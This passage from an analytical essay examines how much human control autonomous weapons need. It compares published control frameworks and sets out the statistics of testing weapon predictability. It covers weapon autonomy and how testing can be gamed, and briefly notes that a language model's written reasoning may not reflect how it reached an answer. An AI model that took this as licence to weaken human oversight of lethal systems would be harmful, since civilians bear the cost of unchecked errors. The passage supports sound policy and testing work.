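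The best reply to Boothby's question about discrimination is that an unexplained process can be discriminating, because the legal test is what a weapon can distinguish, not whether anyone can describe how. In 1996 the International Court of Justice referred to weapons "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". Kwik and Van Engers also cite the Yugoslavia tribunal, which regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb, not because its workings were unexplained.

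A state needs good reason to believe that a weapon will discriminate between lawful and unlawful targets when its forces use it. Tests provide that reason for conditions similar to those tested, and a faithful explanation can help show how far the results apply beyond them. A state might therefore lawfully approve an opaque weapon for one well-tested setting and refuse it for a crowded city. Kwik and Van Engers argue that using fully opaque AI could violate the law, partly because states could not evaluate it properly. Their argument seems right for weapons meant for many settings, but too strict for a narrow use that testers can reproduce closely.

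According to Boothby, commanders may assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, within any limits the state's legal review has set. If so, those who test and review a weapon most need evidence that it can discriminate. Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that could make an AI system perform incorrectly. This is probably impossible for a complex system, so reviewers will have to decide how much ignorance they can accept.

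### Investigating an attack

States must try to stop violations of the law of war from happening again, and must prosecute people for the most serious ones. Both tasks are harder if nobody can find out why an attack went wrong. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that courts consider a defendant's intentions, circumstances and explanations when they assess guilt, and argues that investigators need similar information about a machine's behaviour to decide who is liable for the harm.

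Kovite (2019) replies in *I, Black Box* that this overestimates how well people can explain their own decisions. In one experiment, students who had memorised the words "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They explained that they liked the box or that their mother used it, and none mentioned the words. Kovite suspects that something similar happened when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. Petrov gave sensible reasons, such as the small number of missiles, but also reported "a funny feeling in my gut", which Kovite thinks probably mattered more.

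Such hidden influences can be deadly. In Afghanistan in 2011, American soldiers called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with sickles, whom they had mistaken for men building a fighting position, at least one of them armed. The soldiers had come under attack in the area every day of the previous week, and Kovite suggests that this made them see danger where there was none.

Kovite is sceptical only of human explanations and concludes that explainable AI might be easier to correct than human judgement. That depends on the AI's explanations accurately reflecting how it makes decisions. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) warns that supposedly explainable models can be as opaque in practice as models without explanations. Kozlovski cites similar research on language models, whose written reasoning can look convincing without reflecting how they reached an answer, the same defect that Kovite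 finds in human explanations.

In defence of human decision-makers, Boothby argues that people can identify, understand and learn from human errors, but may not be able to find out what went wrong in an AI process, or not soon enough. Kovite's experiments count against this if understanding an error means knowing everything that influenced the person. But investigators can often learn enough from what people said and did. In 2015, American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz that they had mistaken for a building held by the Taliban, killing about 40 civilians. Before the attack, one of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The answer was that they were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound, although the question had put that in doubt.

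Investigators of an autonomous attack may have no such conversation to study, but they can run the sensor data through a saved copy of the software if the records survive. An explanation that nobody can check against records would be weak evidence in court.

### Who needs an explanation, and when

Only the argument about informed approval calls for an explanation to the operator at the moment of attack, and only when the operator can refuse the target, has time to consider the explanation, and has relevant information that the software lacks. An officer who reviews proposed targets the day before an air strike may well meet all these conditions, but a sailor supervising a gun that shoots down missiles has too little time. Kwik and Van Engers have doubts about opaque weapons, but they think it is probably unreasonable to expect commanders to interpret software in the field. They want designers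 and testers to interpret it earlier and pass on what they learn about the weapon's weaknesses.

On the argument about responsibility, the commander and the officials who approved the weapon also need an explanation before launch. Testers and engineers need a more detailed one to correct faults before the weapon enters service and after a serious error. Investigators can wait for theirs until after the attack, provided someone has arranged to save the sensor data and the version of the software the weapon was running.

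A loitering munition without a radio link could therefore satisfy all four arguments without explaining anything in flight. That alone would not justify omitting the link, because it also lets an operator respond if a school bus parks beside the radar after launch.

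## Matching the degree of control to the machine and the setting

Several researchers have proposed general schemes for deciding how much human control a weapon needs, including when a munition must have a radio link to an operator. Some researchers set the same minimum for every weapon. Others vary it with the machine, its target and its surroundings, so they must decide how much, if at all, to lower it for machines that are predictable or explainable.

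### The same minimum for every weapon

Several of these schemes use a version of a five-level scale of human control. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, set it out in 2018 as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists possible targets and a person chooses among them.
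3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it without anyone's involvement.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal. Level 2 could be acceptable if the operator has the time and attention to think about each target, but a ranked list is risky because people tend to accept whatever is at the top. Sharkey rejects levels 3, 4 and 5.

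The reasons come from psychology. People think quickly and automatically by default, which suppresses doubt and fills gaps with a plausible story. An observer may mistake farm workers loading rakes onto a truck for fighters loading rifles. A man firing a rifle may look hostile until someone notices the wolf attacking his goats. Slower, deliberate thinking can catch such mistakes, but stress and haste easily disrupt it. Sharkey cites an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators at level 3 became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. He cites the American Patriot missile system as evidence against level 4. It shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people.

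Sharkey's minimum requirements for human control are the same for every weapon and setting. Whoever orders an attack must know the situation in the target area, take an active part, have time to deliberate, and be able to respond to unexpected changes and stop the attack quickly. These requirements apply in full even if the weapon is predictable or explainable. Requiring the ability to respond to unexpected changes implies that predictions will sometimes fail.

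The evidence does not fully support the rule. Cummings's experiment suggests that people approve bad recommendations too readily, but an operator who stops only half of a weapon's wrong attacks still prevents a great deal of harm. The levels are also a poor guide to how carefully the operator thinks. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, accept that a person who chooses from a list or approves a target may have real control. But they regard the weapon as an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled if that person merely rubber-stamps the machine's calculation.

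### A strict default with agreed exceptions

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, use nearly the same five levels but reject a single minimum for all weapons. Calvert (2025) summarises their approach in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. They want people to keep three roles: preventing a weapon's failures from causing unlawful harm, remaining answerable for what it does, and making the moral decisions. To work out how much human control these roles require, they propose "if-then" rules based on what the mission is, where the weapon will operate and how it performs its tasks.

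Their default is level 1 or 2, and a weapon may have less human control only if states have agreed on an exception for that kind of weapon and use. They suggest level 4 might be enough for weapons that only defend against objects such as incoming missiles. Level 3 might be enough when people have chosen the target in advance and the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. It might also be enough for attacks on people in a desert or on the high seas with no civilians present, because someone could still check whether the people were surrendering or wounded. They would exclude level 5 unless the limits on space and time were so tight that the commander had in effect chosen the target.

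Loitering, learning and swarming count against a weapon because they make its behaviour harder to predict. Neither good test results nor explainability is enough by itself to earn a state an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat explainability as a design requirement, so operators should be able to find out why the machine proposes a target. Operators of a gun that fires within seconds would benefit more from a clear account of the firing rules beforehand.

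### Trading one kind of control for another

Boulanin and colleagues wrote their report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC. It followed a two-day workshop in 2019 at which experts worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They concluded that no single combination of controls would suit every case, and grouped the available controls into three types:

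- limits on the weapon, such as its types of target, area, flight time and explosive effects, and mechanisms that deactivate it if something goes wrong
- control of the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out with barriers, warnings or an exclusion zone
- human supervision, with the power to intervene.

They expect most uses to need all three, but a weakness in one can be a reason to strengthen the others. If the enemy is likely to jam the radio link, for example, the commander should rely more on a narrow range of targets and on a mechanism that ends the mission.

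Whatever the weapon and setting, users must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects where they use it, and they must exercise their own judgement and intent in each attack. For weapons that target people, Boulanin and colleagues think supervision or direct remote control is likely to be always necessary, because someone can surrender or be wounded at any moment. For weapons that target objects, they accept that supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow circumstances.

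Predictability matters more in this scheme than in any of the others. The controls exist to reduce unpredictability or compensate for it, so a predictable weapon in predictable surroundings can need less supervision. Explainability matters because users must understand a weapon well enough to foresee its behaviour, which is harder with machine learning. However, Boulanin and colleagues do not specify how certain "reasonable certainty" is, so commanders might disagree about whether a 1% chance of hitting the wrong target is acceptable.

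Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* describes how a NATO research group treated predictability as one of six dimensions of human control, each a matter of degree. People should be free to choose among courses of action, able to change the machine's behaviour, and have enough time to do so. They should also understand the situation, understand the machine, including the reasons for its recommendations, and be able to predict what it will do.

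On this view, predictability is part of control, not a reason to have less of it. The two views differ less than they seem to, since foresight adds to control before use and so may reduce the control needed during use. But the NATO group's framing has a practical advantage because it also directs attention to the other five dimensions. For example, a predictable weapon that leaves nobody time to act still does badly on one of them.

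Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) also treats predictability as one of several facets of control. In Kwik's framework, people can predict a weapon's behaviour by knowing the weapon and its surroundings and by restricting the context in which they use it. A manufacturer therefore can't certify once and for all that a weapon is predictable, because its predictability depends partly on the commander and the place.

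The NATO group also drafted sample requirements for engineers. Under one, a system must give trained people the information they need to predict its behaviour with "[sufficient accuracy]", and each project team must replace the bracketed words with something measurable. This is useful because it commits the team to a standard that testers can check. But the group does not set the standard, so a lenient project team could choose one that its machine already meets.

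Boardman and McNeish note that supervision may be impossible if the enemy jams communications, the machine must react faster than a person can, or there are too many machines to watch. Control in advance may then be "the only feasible option", though it may still not be enough.

### Dividing up the robot and its life

The schemes described so far mostly concern weapons, but *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019), written for the Dutch defence ministry and published by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, deals with military robots of every kind. Its framework covers human control in three areas: the robot's life cycle, from design, manufacture and testing to operation and eventual scrapping or resale; its sub-systems, such as those for movement, sensing and weapons; and the sequence of decisions in a mission, divided into observing, orienting, deciding and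 acting.

An army can automate one part of a robot and keep close control of another. For example, a drone could fly itself while a person decides whether it fires. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal recommend further automating movement and sensing, which they consider less controversial, while armies work out what human control of weapons requires.

They name explainability and predictability among the main factors that affect how much human control is acceptable. They argue mostly that operators who cannot understand or foresee what a robot will do have less control over the outcome and are harder to hold responsible for it. They do not propose a rule that an explainable, predictable robot needs less control. They suggest that operators need something like a driver's knowledge of a car, since a driver may not understand the engine but knows what the warning lights mean. They don't expect operators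 to understand every detail, because the software of an F-35 fighter jet runs to 24 million lines of code.

Operators' knowledge of a robot can go out of date. Experts at a session in The Hague argued that operators would need to train with a robot again after each software update. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal compare this with the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8. Boeing had added an automatic system to a familiar type of aircraft without telling pilots enough about it, and the pilots could not override it in time when it malfunctioned. An army that loosens control because its operators know a robot well should therefore check that they know the current version.

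Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, proposes a framework for human control of any autonomous system, including cars and surgical robots. Users and remote supervisors have near control, while designers, trainers, regulators and society at large have distant control through updates, training and rules. Somebody in this chain must know what the machine can and cannot do, and Calvert recommends built-in safeguards in case one part fails. Calvert criticises Kwik's framework for concentrating on the operator and leaving out most of the others.

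Calvert based these principles on published research and consultations with experts rather than weapons trials, and considers the exact division of control between person and machine too specific to each application to generalise. The framework can therefore help an army identify who controls a robot, but it can't help determine whether they have enough control.

### Four robots compared

None of these schemes covers all four robots below, so parts of the comparison extend their reasoning. The gun protects a ship from missiles. The munition is the one that flies over the valley looking for a radar to attack. The armed ground robot carries a camera and a machine gun through a town where people still live. The scouting robot is unarmed and drives ahead of a patrol to look for obstacles and enemy vehicles.

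| Robot | Control before use | Control during use | Where the schemes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence gun | Fixed firing rules; an exclusion zone for aircraft; activation only under threat | A supervisor who can switch it off | Sharkey rejects weapons that a person can only veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider an exception. |
| Radar-hunting munition | A narrow target profile; a small area; a short flight | An operator who chooses or rejects each target by radio | Boulanin and colleagues might allow it without a link where no civilians are at risk. Sharkey would not. |
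| Armed ground robot in a town | Limits on where it may drive; a gun that cannot fire without a command | A person who chooses every target | They largely agree about the gun, but not all of them address how much of the driving to automate. |
| Unarmed scouting robot | Limits on where it may drive; new training after updates | Occasional supervision; a person who checks its reports before anyone attacks | The five levels do not apply. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal cover it directly. |

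A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds, and several may arrive together. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that when people are too slow, stricter limits on the weapon and its surroundings must compensate. Sharkey objects to short veto times partly because they weaken the legal protection of civilians. That reason is less convincing for a gun that fires at missiles, so the ban seems too broad here. But the Patriot, also an air-defence system, killed friendly aircrew. The most important safeguard is therefore to keep aircraft away from the gun, or to keep the gun off while they are near. Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposed exception would still require a supervisor with a veto, but being able to switch the gun off between attacks may achieve more than a theoretical power to veto each burst.

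The schemes differ more deeply over the munition. Because it searches for a long time, Amoroso and Tamburrini's default would require an operator to choose the target, which requires a link. Boulanin and colleagues might exempt it over an empty desert, because it attacks objects and the other limits might protect people well enough. They could hardly exempt it over the valley, where the enemy can move the radar beside a farmhouse, so the schemes probably agree there. Barriers and warnings would not help in the valley, since nobody knows in advance which places to keep people away from. If an army can show that the desert is empty, Boulanin and colleagues' answer seems more reasonable.

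A rule that requires a link between a munition and its operator must also specify what happens when the enemy jams it. If the munition continues alone, the enemy can end the operator's control by jamming the link. If the munition aborts its attack, a cheap jammer can defeat it, which is a real military disadvantage. Some armed forces have accepted such a disadvantage. The Royal Air Force had a missile, Brimstone, that searched for its own targets within an area its operator had marked out. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the air force asked for a modification to let a person select the target with a laser.

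The schemes agree most closely on the armed robot in the town. Even with perfect technical predictability, nobody could foresee who will come round the next corner, or whether a man who was holding a rifle a moment ago has dropped it. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for attacks on people applies only where there are no civilians, so their default of level 1 or 2 would apply here.

However, the driving and the shooting are harder to separate than the Hague framework suggests. If the robot drives itself round a corner and meets an armed man, the operator may have two seconds to decide whether to fire. The operator formally has full control of the gun, but too little time to exercise that control because of how the robot drove. The robot should therefore stop before it enters a place where the operator might have to shoot, and wait until the operator is ready. It should also hold fire if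 it loses its link to the operator.

Such close control needs many people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads, plus one safety officer. If the camera and the gun count as two payloads, one robot needs 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 people, and ten robots need 10 + 20 + 1 = 31. An army short of soldiers will therefore be tempted to claim that its robots need less watching.

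The scouting robot is more typical of military machines than an armed one. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal estimated in 2019 that only 30% of about 500 known robotic and autonomous systems were meant for the use of force. If the scouting robot gets lost, the army will usually lose a machine and some time, so it can drive itself within set limits. But its reports may need more control than its movements. *Robotic and Autonomous Systems in a Military Context* (Rademaker, Arkhipov-Goyal and colleagues, 2021) lists reconnaissance and target acquisition as different uses, and the same robot can switch from one to the other without modification. If its software labels a tractor as a rocket launcher and an artillery officer fires at the reported position, the mistake could kill people even though the robot is unarmed.

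The officer therefore needs the picture as well as the label, and time to look at it. An explanation of the label could also help. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can control each machine separately and still lose control when several work together. Someone has to be responsible for the whole chain from the scout to the artillery.

### Who has to prove that a weapon is predictable

The main objection to graded schemes is that states could abuse them. If predictable weapons need less supervision, a state that wants faster weapons or smaller crews has a reason to call its weapons predictable, and it can keep the test results secret. It can make similar claims about the setting, such as that civilians are unlikely to be in the area. It could also extend a permission in steps that might each look small, from a gun on a warship to one guarding a harbour and then to one in a city. A uniform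 rule such as Sharkey's avoids this because the control it requires doesn't depend on how predictable the weapon is.

There is some reason to fear such abuse. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal observe that each state interprets "meaningful human control" to suit its own needs. They cite a British definition that requires an autonomous system to be capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction". Hardly any existing weapon can do that, so a rule for autonomous systems that used this definition would not cover most current weapons.

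But uniform rules can also be lax. According to Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, two Dutch advisory bodies judged human control sufficient if people had considered factors such as the target, the choice of weapon and the likely collateral damage before deploying an autonomous weapon. Applied to every weapon, this standard could permit the munition over the valley without a link. Rademaker and colleagues describe a fuller Dutch concept of meaningful human control that includes realistic testing and proper training, but they concede that the description is often not conclusive. If a strict uniform rule outlawed the guns that navies rely on against missiles, many states would probably refuse to join or would argue that their guns were not autonomous.

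Amoroso and Tamburrini answer the objection by making strict control the default unless states have agreed otherwise. A state that wants an exception therefore has to justify it, and missing evidence counts against the exception. How much this helps depends on who judges the evidence.

Suppose states claim that 100 types of weapon are predictable enough for looser control, and 20 of these claims are false. If nobody checks the claims, all 20 of those types get looser control. If a careful review rejects 15 of the false claims and, by mistake, 8 of the 80 true ones, 77 types get looser control, 5 of them (about 6%) wrongly. The 8 predictable types rejected by mistake remain under supervision they don't need. A more sympathetic reviewer, such as the ministry that wants to buy the weapons, might reject only 5 of the false claims and none of the true ones. Then 95 types get looser control, 15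 of them (about 16%) wrongly.

Leaving the decision to states collectively takes it away from the buyer, but rivals would then have to agree on each exception. To persuade them, a state might have to reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit, such as which radio signals a munition mistakes for its target. A state that dislikes the default can also stay out of the agreement.

These difficulties are smaller if an exception depends on facts that outsiders can observe. Outsiders can see that a gun is fixed to a ship more easily than they can check how well its owner can predict a trained network's errors. They can also verify that a munition carries only twenty minutes of fuel more easily than they can verify a software timer, which an update could change. States would then write an exception for a kind of weapon and use because it is predictable, instead of each state certifying the predictability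 of its own weapons. The ship's gun would fit such an exception fairly well, but a munition that depends on a secret target profile would not.

Some requirements should also stay in place however good the evidence is. Boulanin and colleagues' position on weapons that target people is an example, because nobody can tell from a good test record whether a particular person is about to surrender.

An exception also needs to end at some point, because a new version of the software or a move to a different region can make the evidence behind it obsolete. Boardman and McNeish say that armies will have to reassess control rapidly during operations, and admit that this will be challenging. With a strict default, a commander would at least know to put an operator back in charge of choosing targets in the meantime or, if the weapon has no link to an operator, not to launch it.

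## Testing whether a military robot is predictable

An army needs evidence that a robot is predictable before using that as a reason to supervise it less. Testers usually begin by stating where and how the army will use the robot. They then try it in simulation, in the field and against people who try to deceive it. They may also prove mathematically that parts of it are correct, and they keep monitoring it once it is in service. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that no single method can provide enough evidence. A method can cover many situations only by simplifying them, so realistic tests are limited to a few.

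### Stating the conditions of use

A test result means little unless testers say which conditions it covers. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers intend it to work. For the loitering munition over the valley, these might include the terrain, the season, the types of enemy radar, the civilian transmitters nearby and any jamming. Testers also need to decide in advance what counts as a failure and how many failures would disqualify the weapon. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), current methods often lack criteria for ending a test, and sometimes it is unclear when testers should reject a system. Without such criteria, a ministry that wants the weapon can keep testing until the results look good enough.

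Testers can try only a sample of the conditions a military robot might meet. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists dozens of factors, from sun angle and snow to bystanders and enemy tactics, and estimates that a robot could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations. Repeating one test many times shows how much the robot's behaviour varies in that setting, but little about how it would behave in others.

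Soldiers also use weapons in ways that nobody planned. The guidebook cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb that American forces acquired to destroy buildings and later learned to use against moving vehicles. People guided those attacks and could adapt to the new targets. If a commander gives an autonomous munition a new kind of target, its test record no longer applies, and the munition may give no sign of this.

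Testers can look for hazards on paper before a robot flies. In one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they list the losses they want to avoid and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every command, they ask what would happen if it came too early, too late or not at all, or lasted too long. They then work out what could cause each dangerous case.

The guidebook summarises a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which a team applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but had not begun flight testing. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. For instance, the rules for handing control between a person and the software were sometimes ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for returning control to a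 person may itself have been unsafe. This suggests that passing the required reviews is weak evidence that people have foreseen what could go wrong, although the numbers do not give a failure rate and nobody knows how many issues the team missed.

### Simulation and field trials

Testers can connect a robot's software to a simulated world that runs faster than real time. According to the guidebook, they could try trillions of scenarios this way. But simulation can reveal only the problems its programmers made possible. If they left out weather radars, the simulated munition will never attack one, however many scenarios the testers try.

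Field trials are more realistic than simulations, but there are far fewer of them. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to Congress, the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" and cites range safety, security, cost and logistics as limits. It wants testers to keep checking simulations against physical tests. To save money, testers can first put the software on a substitute aircraft, anything from a foam hobby plane to a converted fighter.

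The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends alternating between simulation and field trials. Testers start with large batches of cheap tests on one component, such as a camera and its recognition software, to find the conditions in which it begins to fail. They then hold the expensive field trials in those conditions, because a test that the robot is sure to pass or fail teaches them little. If the field results disagree with the simulation, the simulation probably contains a mistake, so testers correct it and run it again. They gradually add components until they are testing the whole robot.

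The number of field trials also limits how far testers can trust the simulation. If they repeat 30 simulated searches in the field and get the same result every time, the simulation and the field could still disagree in up to about 10% of searches, by the calculation explained below. Simulated successes, however many there are, would therefore not show that the real failure rate is lower than that.

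Searching for failures also differs from measuring how often they happen. If testers choose the 50 hardest cases they can find and the munition fails 10, its failure rate in ordinary use is probably well below 20%. To estimate that rate, they need trials chosen at random from the intended conditions, in realistic proportions. They also need cases that the developers have not seen. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires an independent set of test data that testers do not share with developers and that includes some examples unlike the training data. Testers should report the results for those examples separately, because a combined failure rate would not show how the system performs on either those examples or ordinary cases.

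Even a sound measurement of the software may not show how well the weapon works in operation, according to a report on testing military AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025). A receiver might identify 99% of recorded radar signals correctly but do much worse on a vibrating aircraft in heavy radio traffic.

### Deception and proof

In adversarial testing, a team plays the enemy and might try to deceive the munition with decoy transmitters or disguised radars. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that the team's assumptions about the enemy may be wrong. Failure rates are also less useful here, because an enemy does not choose signals at random. A munition that misreads one signal in a million is unlikely to meet that signal by chance, but an enemy who discovers that signal can transmit it repeatedly. A more informative test report would include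 how long the team took to deceive the munition, and what equipment and inside knowledge it needed.

A correct result can also hide a successful deception. Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank who relies on a data feed with an excellent record. The enemy has secretly taken over the feed and uses it to report civilians in front of a building the soldier is about to hit. By coincidence, civilians are there, so the report is correct, but it would have been the same if the street had been empty. A tester who checked only whether answers were correct would count this as a success. Testers therefore need to change the facts and check that the output changes too, for example by switching off the radar and seeing whether the munition still reports a match.

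Mathematical verification can cover every case within its assumptions, so it can establish some properties more firmly than any number of trials could. In model checking, engineers build a simplified model of the software and have a program check every state the model can reach. In theorem proving, they construct a logical proof that the design meets its specification. For example, they might prove that the munition cannot arm its warhead unless its position reading is inside the search area, whatever the recognition software reports.

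But the proof covers only the munition's position reading, which can be wrong. If an enemy transmits false satellite-navigation signals, the munition could arm outside the area without violating the rule. Engineers also can't prove that the munition attacks only enemy radars, because nobody can define "enemy radar" precisely enough in terms of the signals the munition receives. The guidebook adds that these methods become expensive for very large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

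### What a clean record shows

Suppose that each trial of the munition is a complete search ending in an attack, and that a trial fails if the munition attacks the wrong thing. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When testers have seen no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that result would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

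A bound of 1% on the failure rate therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure, and a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a munition that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. With one failure in n trials, the bound is about 4.7/n, so a bound of 1% needs about 470 trials. With two failures, it needs about 630.

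These bounds show how much supervision the munition still needs. A cautious calculation assumes that the true failure rate equals the bound. The formula for residual error then gives the share of wrong attacks that a supervisor must stop to stay within the earlier limit of five unstopped wrong attacks per 1,000.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on wrong attacks | Share the supervisor must stop |
|---|---|---|
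| 30 | 10% | 95% |
| 60 | 5% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 83% |
| 300 | 1% | 50% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0% |

After 300 clean trials, the army still needs a supervisor who stops at least half of the wrong attacks, and it would have to test separately whether its operators can do that. After 600, the munition meets the limit without a supervisor, but only in conditions like those of the trials. At a hypothetical price of $100,000 per munition, 600 trials would cost $60 million if each used one up. Testers could save much of this by using munitions that carry no warhead and pull up before impact, then recovering them for reuse.

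Published trials of a real radar-hunting weapon are much smaller. The AARGM-ER is an American missile that homes in on air-defence radars, though it does not loiter. According to FlightGlobal's summary of DOT&E's findings, the missile was tested three times against simulated air defences at the China Lake range in California in fiscal year 2025. Only one test succeeded, and the other two had performance discrepancies. If the tests were independent and alike, one success in three would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%. DOT&E did not expect the missile's main operational test until after the first units were ready to use it, which was planned for early fiscal year 2027. The three tests may have had another purpose, such as finding faults to fix, but a commander could not have learned from them how often the missile would hit the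 wrong radar.

The number of trials grows quickly if every setting needs its own bound on the failure rate. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and five types of target make 60 combinations. A bound of 1% for each requires 60 × 300 = 18,000 clean trials, and a bound of 0.5% requires 36,000. With 300 trials per combination, a combination with a failure rate of 1% still has about a 5% chance of passing, so one or two bad ones among the 60 might pass. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5%, testers need about 700 clean trials per combination, or 42,000 in all.

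Testers can reduce these numbers if they have good reason to think some conditions do not matter. If rain hardly affects a radio receiver, for instance, they can combine results from different weather. DOT&E also favours designed experiments, in which testers vary several factors at once and use statistics to separate their effects. This saves many trials when each factor has roughly the same effect whatever the others are. It is riskier with learned software, which may fail only when several conditions occur together.

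The trials must also be independent. If testers fly the munition 300 times past the same ten models of civilian radar, and it either always or never confuses a given model with its target, they have run only ten independent trials. If it confuses none of the ten, testers can conclude only that it confuses no more than about 26% of all models, assuming they picked the ten at random.

### When the setting changes

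A bound of 1% applies to the average failure rate across the mixture of conditions in the trials. Suppose testers divide 300 trials equally among the 60 combinations, five to each, and the munition passes them all, even though it attacks the wrong thing 30% of the time in one combination, say radars of a certain type on a snowy mountain, and never in the others. Its average failure rate is 30% ÷ 60 = 0.5%, so the bound is correct. But the munition has a 0.7^5, or about 17%, chance of passing all five trials on the mountain, so roughly one test programme in six would miss the problem.

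If the war then takes place on that mountain, 30% of attacks will be wrong, and a supervisor would have to stop more than 98% of those to meet the limit. The test results had suggested that stopping half would be enough. The software is the same and the arithmetic was correct, but a condition that was present in one trial in 60 is now present in every attack.

The bound is even less useful for conditions that were absent from the trials. The Department of Defense's guidebook mentions a surveillance aircraft that relies on satellite navigation and later has to fly where the enemy jams the signal, and a ground vehicle that learned to drive on American roads and is then sent to the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left. More trials in the old setting would not produce a bound for the new one. To apply the old bound there, someone has to argue that the two settings are alike in every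 respect that affects the machine, which is difficult when nobody knows what the machine relies on.

Richard and colleagues think this step is the weakest part of testing AI agents for command. They say justified confidence requires a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that an agent's test results can satisfy official procedures without justifying conclusions about its behaviour in the field. They prefer narrower claims, which would suit the munition too. "At most 1% wrong attacks in this valley in summer, against these two types of radar" is easier to support than "at most 1% wrong attacks", and a commander can see when it stops applying.

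### Monitoring in service

Some faults are too rare for testers to find. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses has about a 74% chance of never appearing in 300 trials, but will probably appear several times in 5,000 uses. Under the guidebook, testing should therefore continue after delivery, with recorded data, user reports, and teams that keep trying to make the system fail.

Monitoring works better for a scouting robot, which returns with its records, than for a munition that destroys itself. If nobody visits the place the munition struck, the army may hear nothing and assume the attack was correct. Suppose an army has no reports of error after 300 attacks, but would learn of only one wrong attack in three. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, rather than the 1% it would be if every error were reported. Monitoring also finds a fault only after it has occurred, when it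 may already have killed someone, so it is a poor reason to shorten testing before deployment.

For Richard and colleagues, officials must keep renewing the decision to put an agent into service. They suggest setting conditions under which evidence expires and making a named party responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The munition's permission to fly without a supervisor might lapse after six months, or as soon as a new type of civilian radar appears in the region.

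### Warnings and fallbacks

Engineers can try to make a robot detect when conditions differ from those it was tested in. A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares each new signal with the training data and gives a warning if the signal is too different. Suppose a munition receives 1,000 signals, 10 of them unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar signals and 5% of the others. It gives about 59 warnings, 50 of them false, and misses one unfamiliar signal. An operator could investigate the warnings, but a munition without a radio link would have to either ignore them or call off the attack. If it called off the attack after every warning, it would also fail to attack about one genuine target in twenty.

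The 90% in this example is doubtful, because testers can measure it only with unfamiliar signals that they have thought of. A detector also misses any difference that its measurements don't capture. It would not have flagged the weather radar in the earlier example, because only the antenna's rotation speed, which the software ignored, distinguished that radar.

Confidence scores have a similar weakness. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the identifications that score 90% are correct. Suppose nine in ten target radars produce a certain signal pattern, and so do one in ten look-alikes. In a test with equal numbers of both, 90% of the sources with this pattern are targets, so 90% is the correct score. But if the valley contains nine look-alikes for every target, only half of the sources with the pattern are targets, and the software will still display 90%. Engineers could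 correct the score if they knew the proportions, but a commander seldom knows how many transmitters of each kind are in enemy territory.

A fallback controller is a simpler program that monitors the main one and takes over when it is about to break a limit. The Department of Defense's guidebook says that certification can rely on weaker evidence if the robot has a validated fallback controller, because the controller can keep the robot within agreed limits even if the complicated software fails. This is probably the most useful of these remedies for limits that a robot can measure, such as its position, altitude or flight time. It is much less useful for preventing harm to civilians, since no simple program can tell whether a building is occupied. The guidebook also calls defining the boundary of safe behaviour a significant challenge, and the fallback controller needs its own tests.

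The robot's fallback behaviour must also be safe. A ground robot can often stop, but an airborne munition with a live warhead has to land somewhere. Devitt describes a drone that normally identifies targets using its own camera, a human operator and separate intelligence. If it loses communications, it has only the camera and may have to withdraw.

### Retesting after updates

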